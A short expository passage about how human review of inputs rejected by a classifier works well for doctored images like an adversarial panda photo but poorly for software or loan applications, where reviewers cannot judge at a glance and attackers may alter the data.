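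How well people review rejected inputs also depends on the kind of input. A reviewer who receives the doctored photograph of a panda will see a panda, so rejection works very well in such cases, as long as somebody has time to look. But reviewers of software or loan applications can't see at a glance whether a program is malicious or a borrower will repay, and an attacker may have altered the information they rely on to decide.
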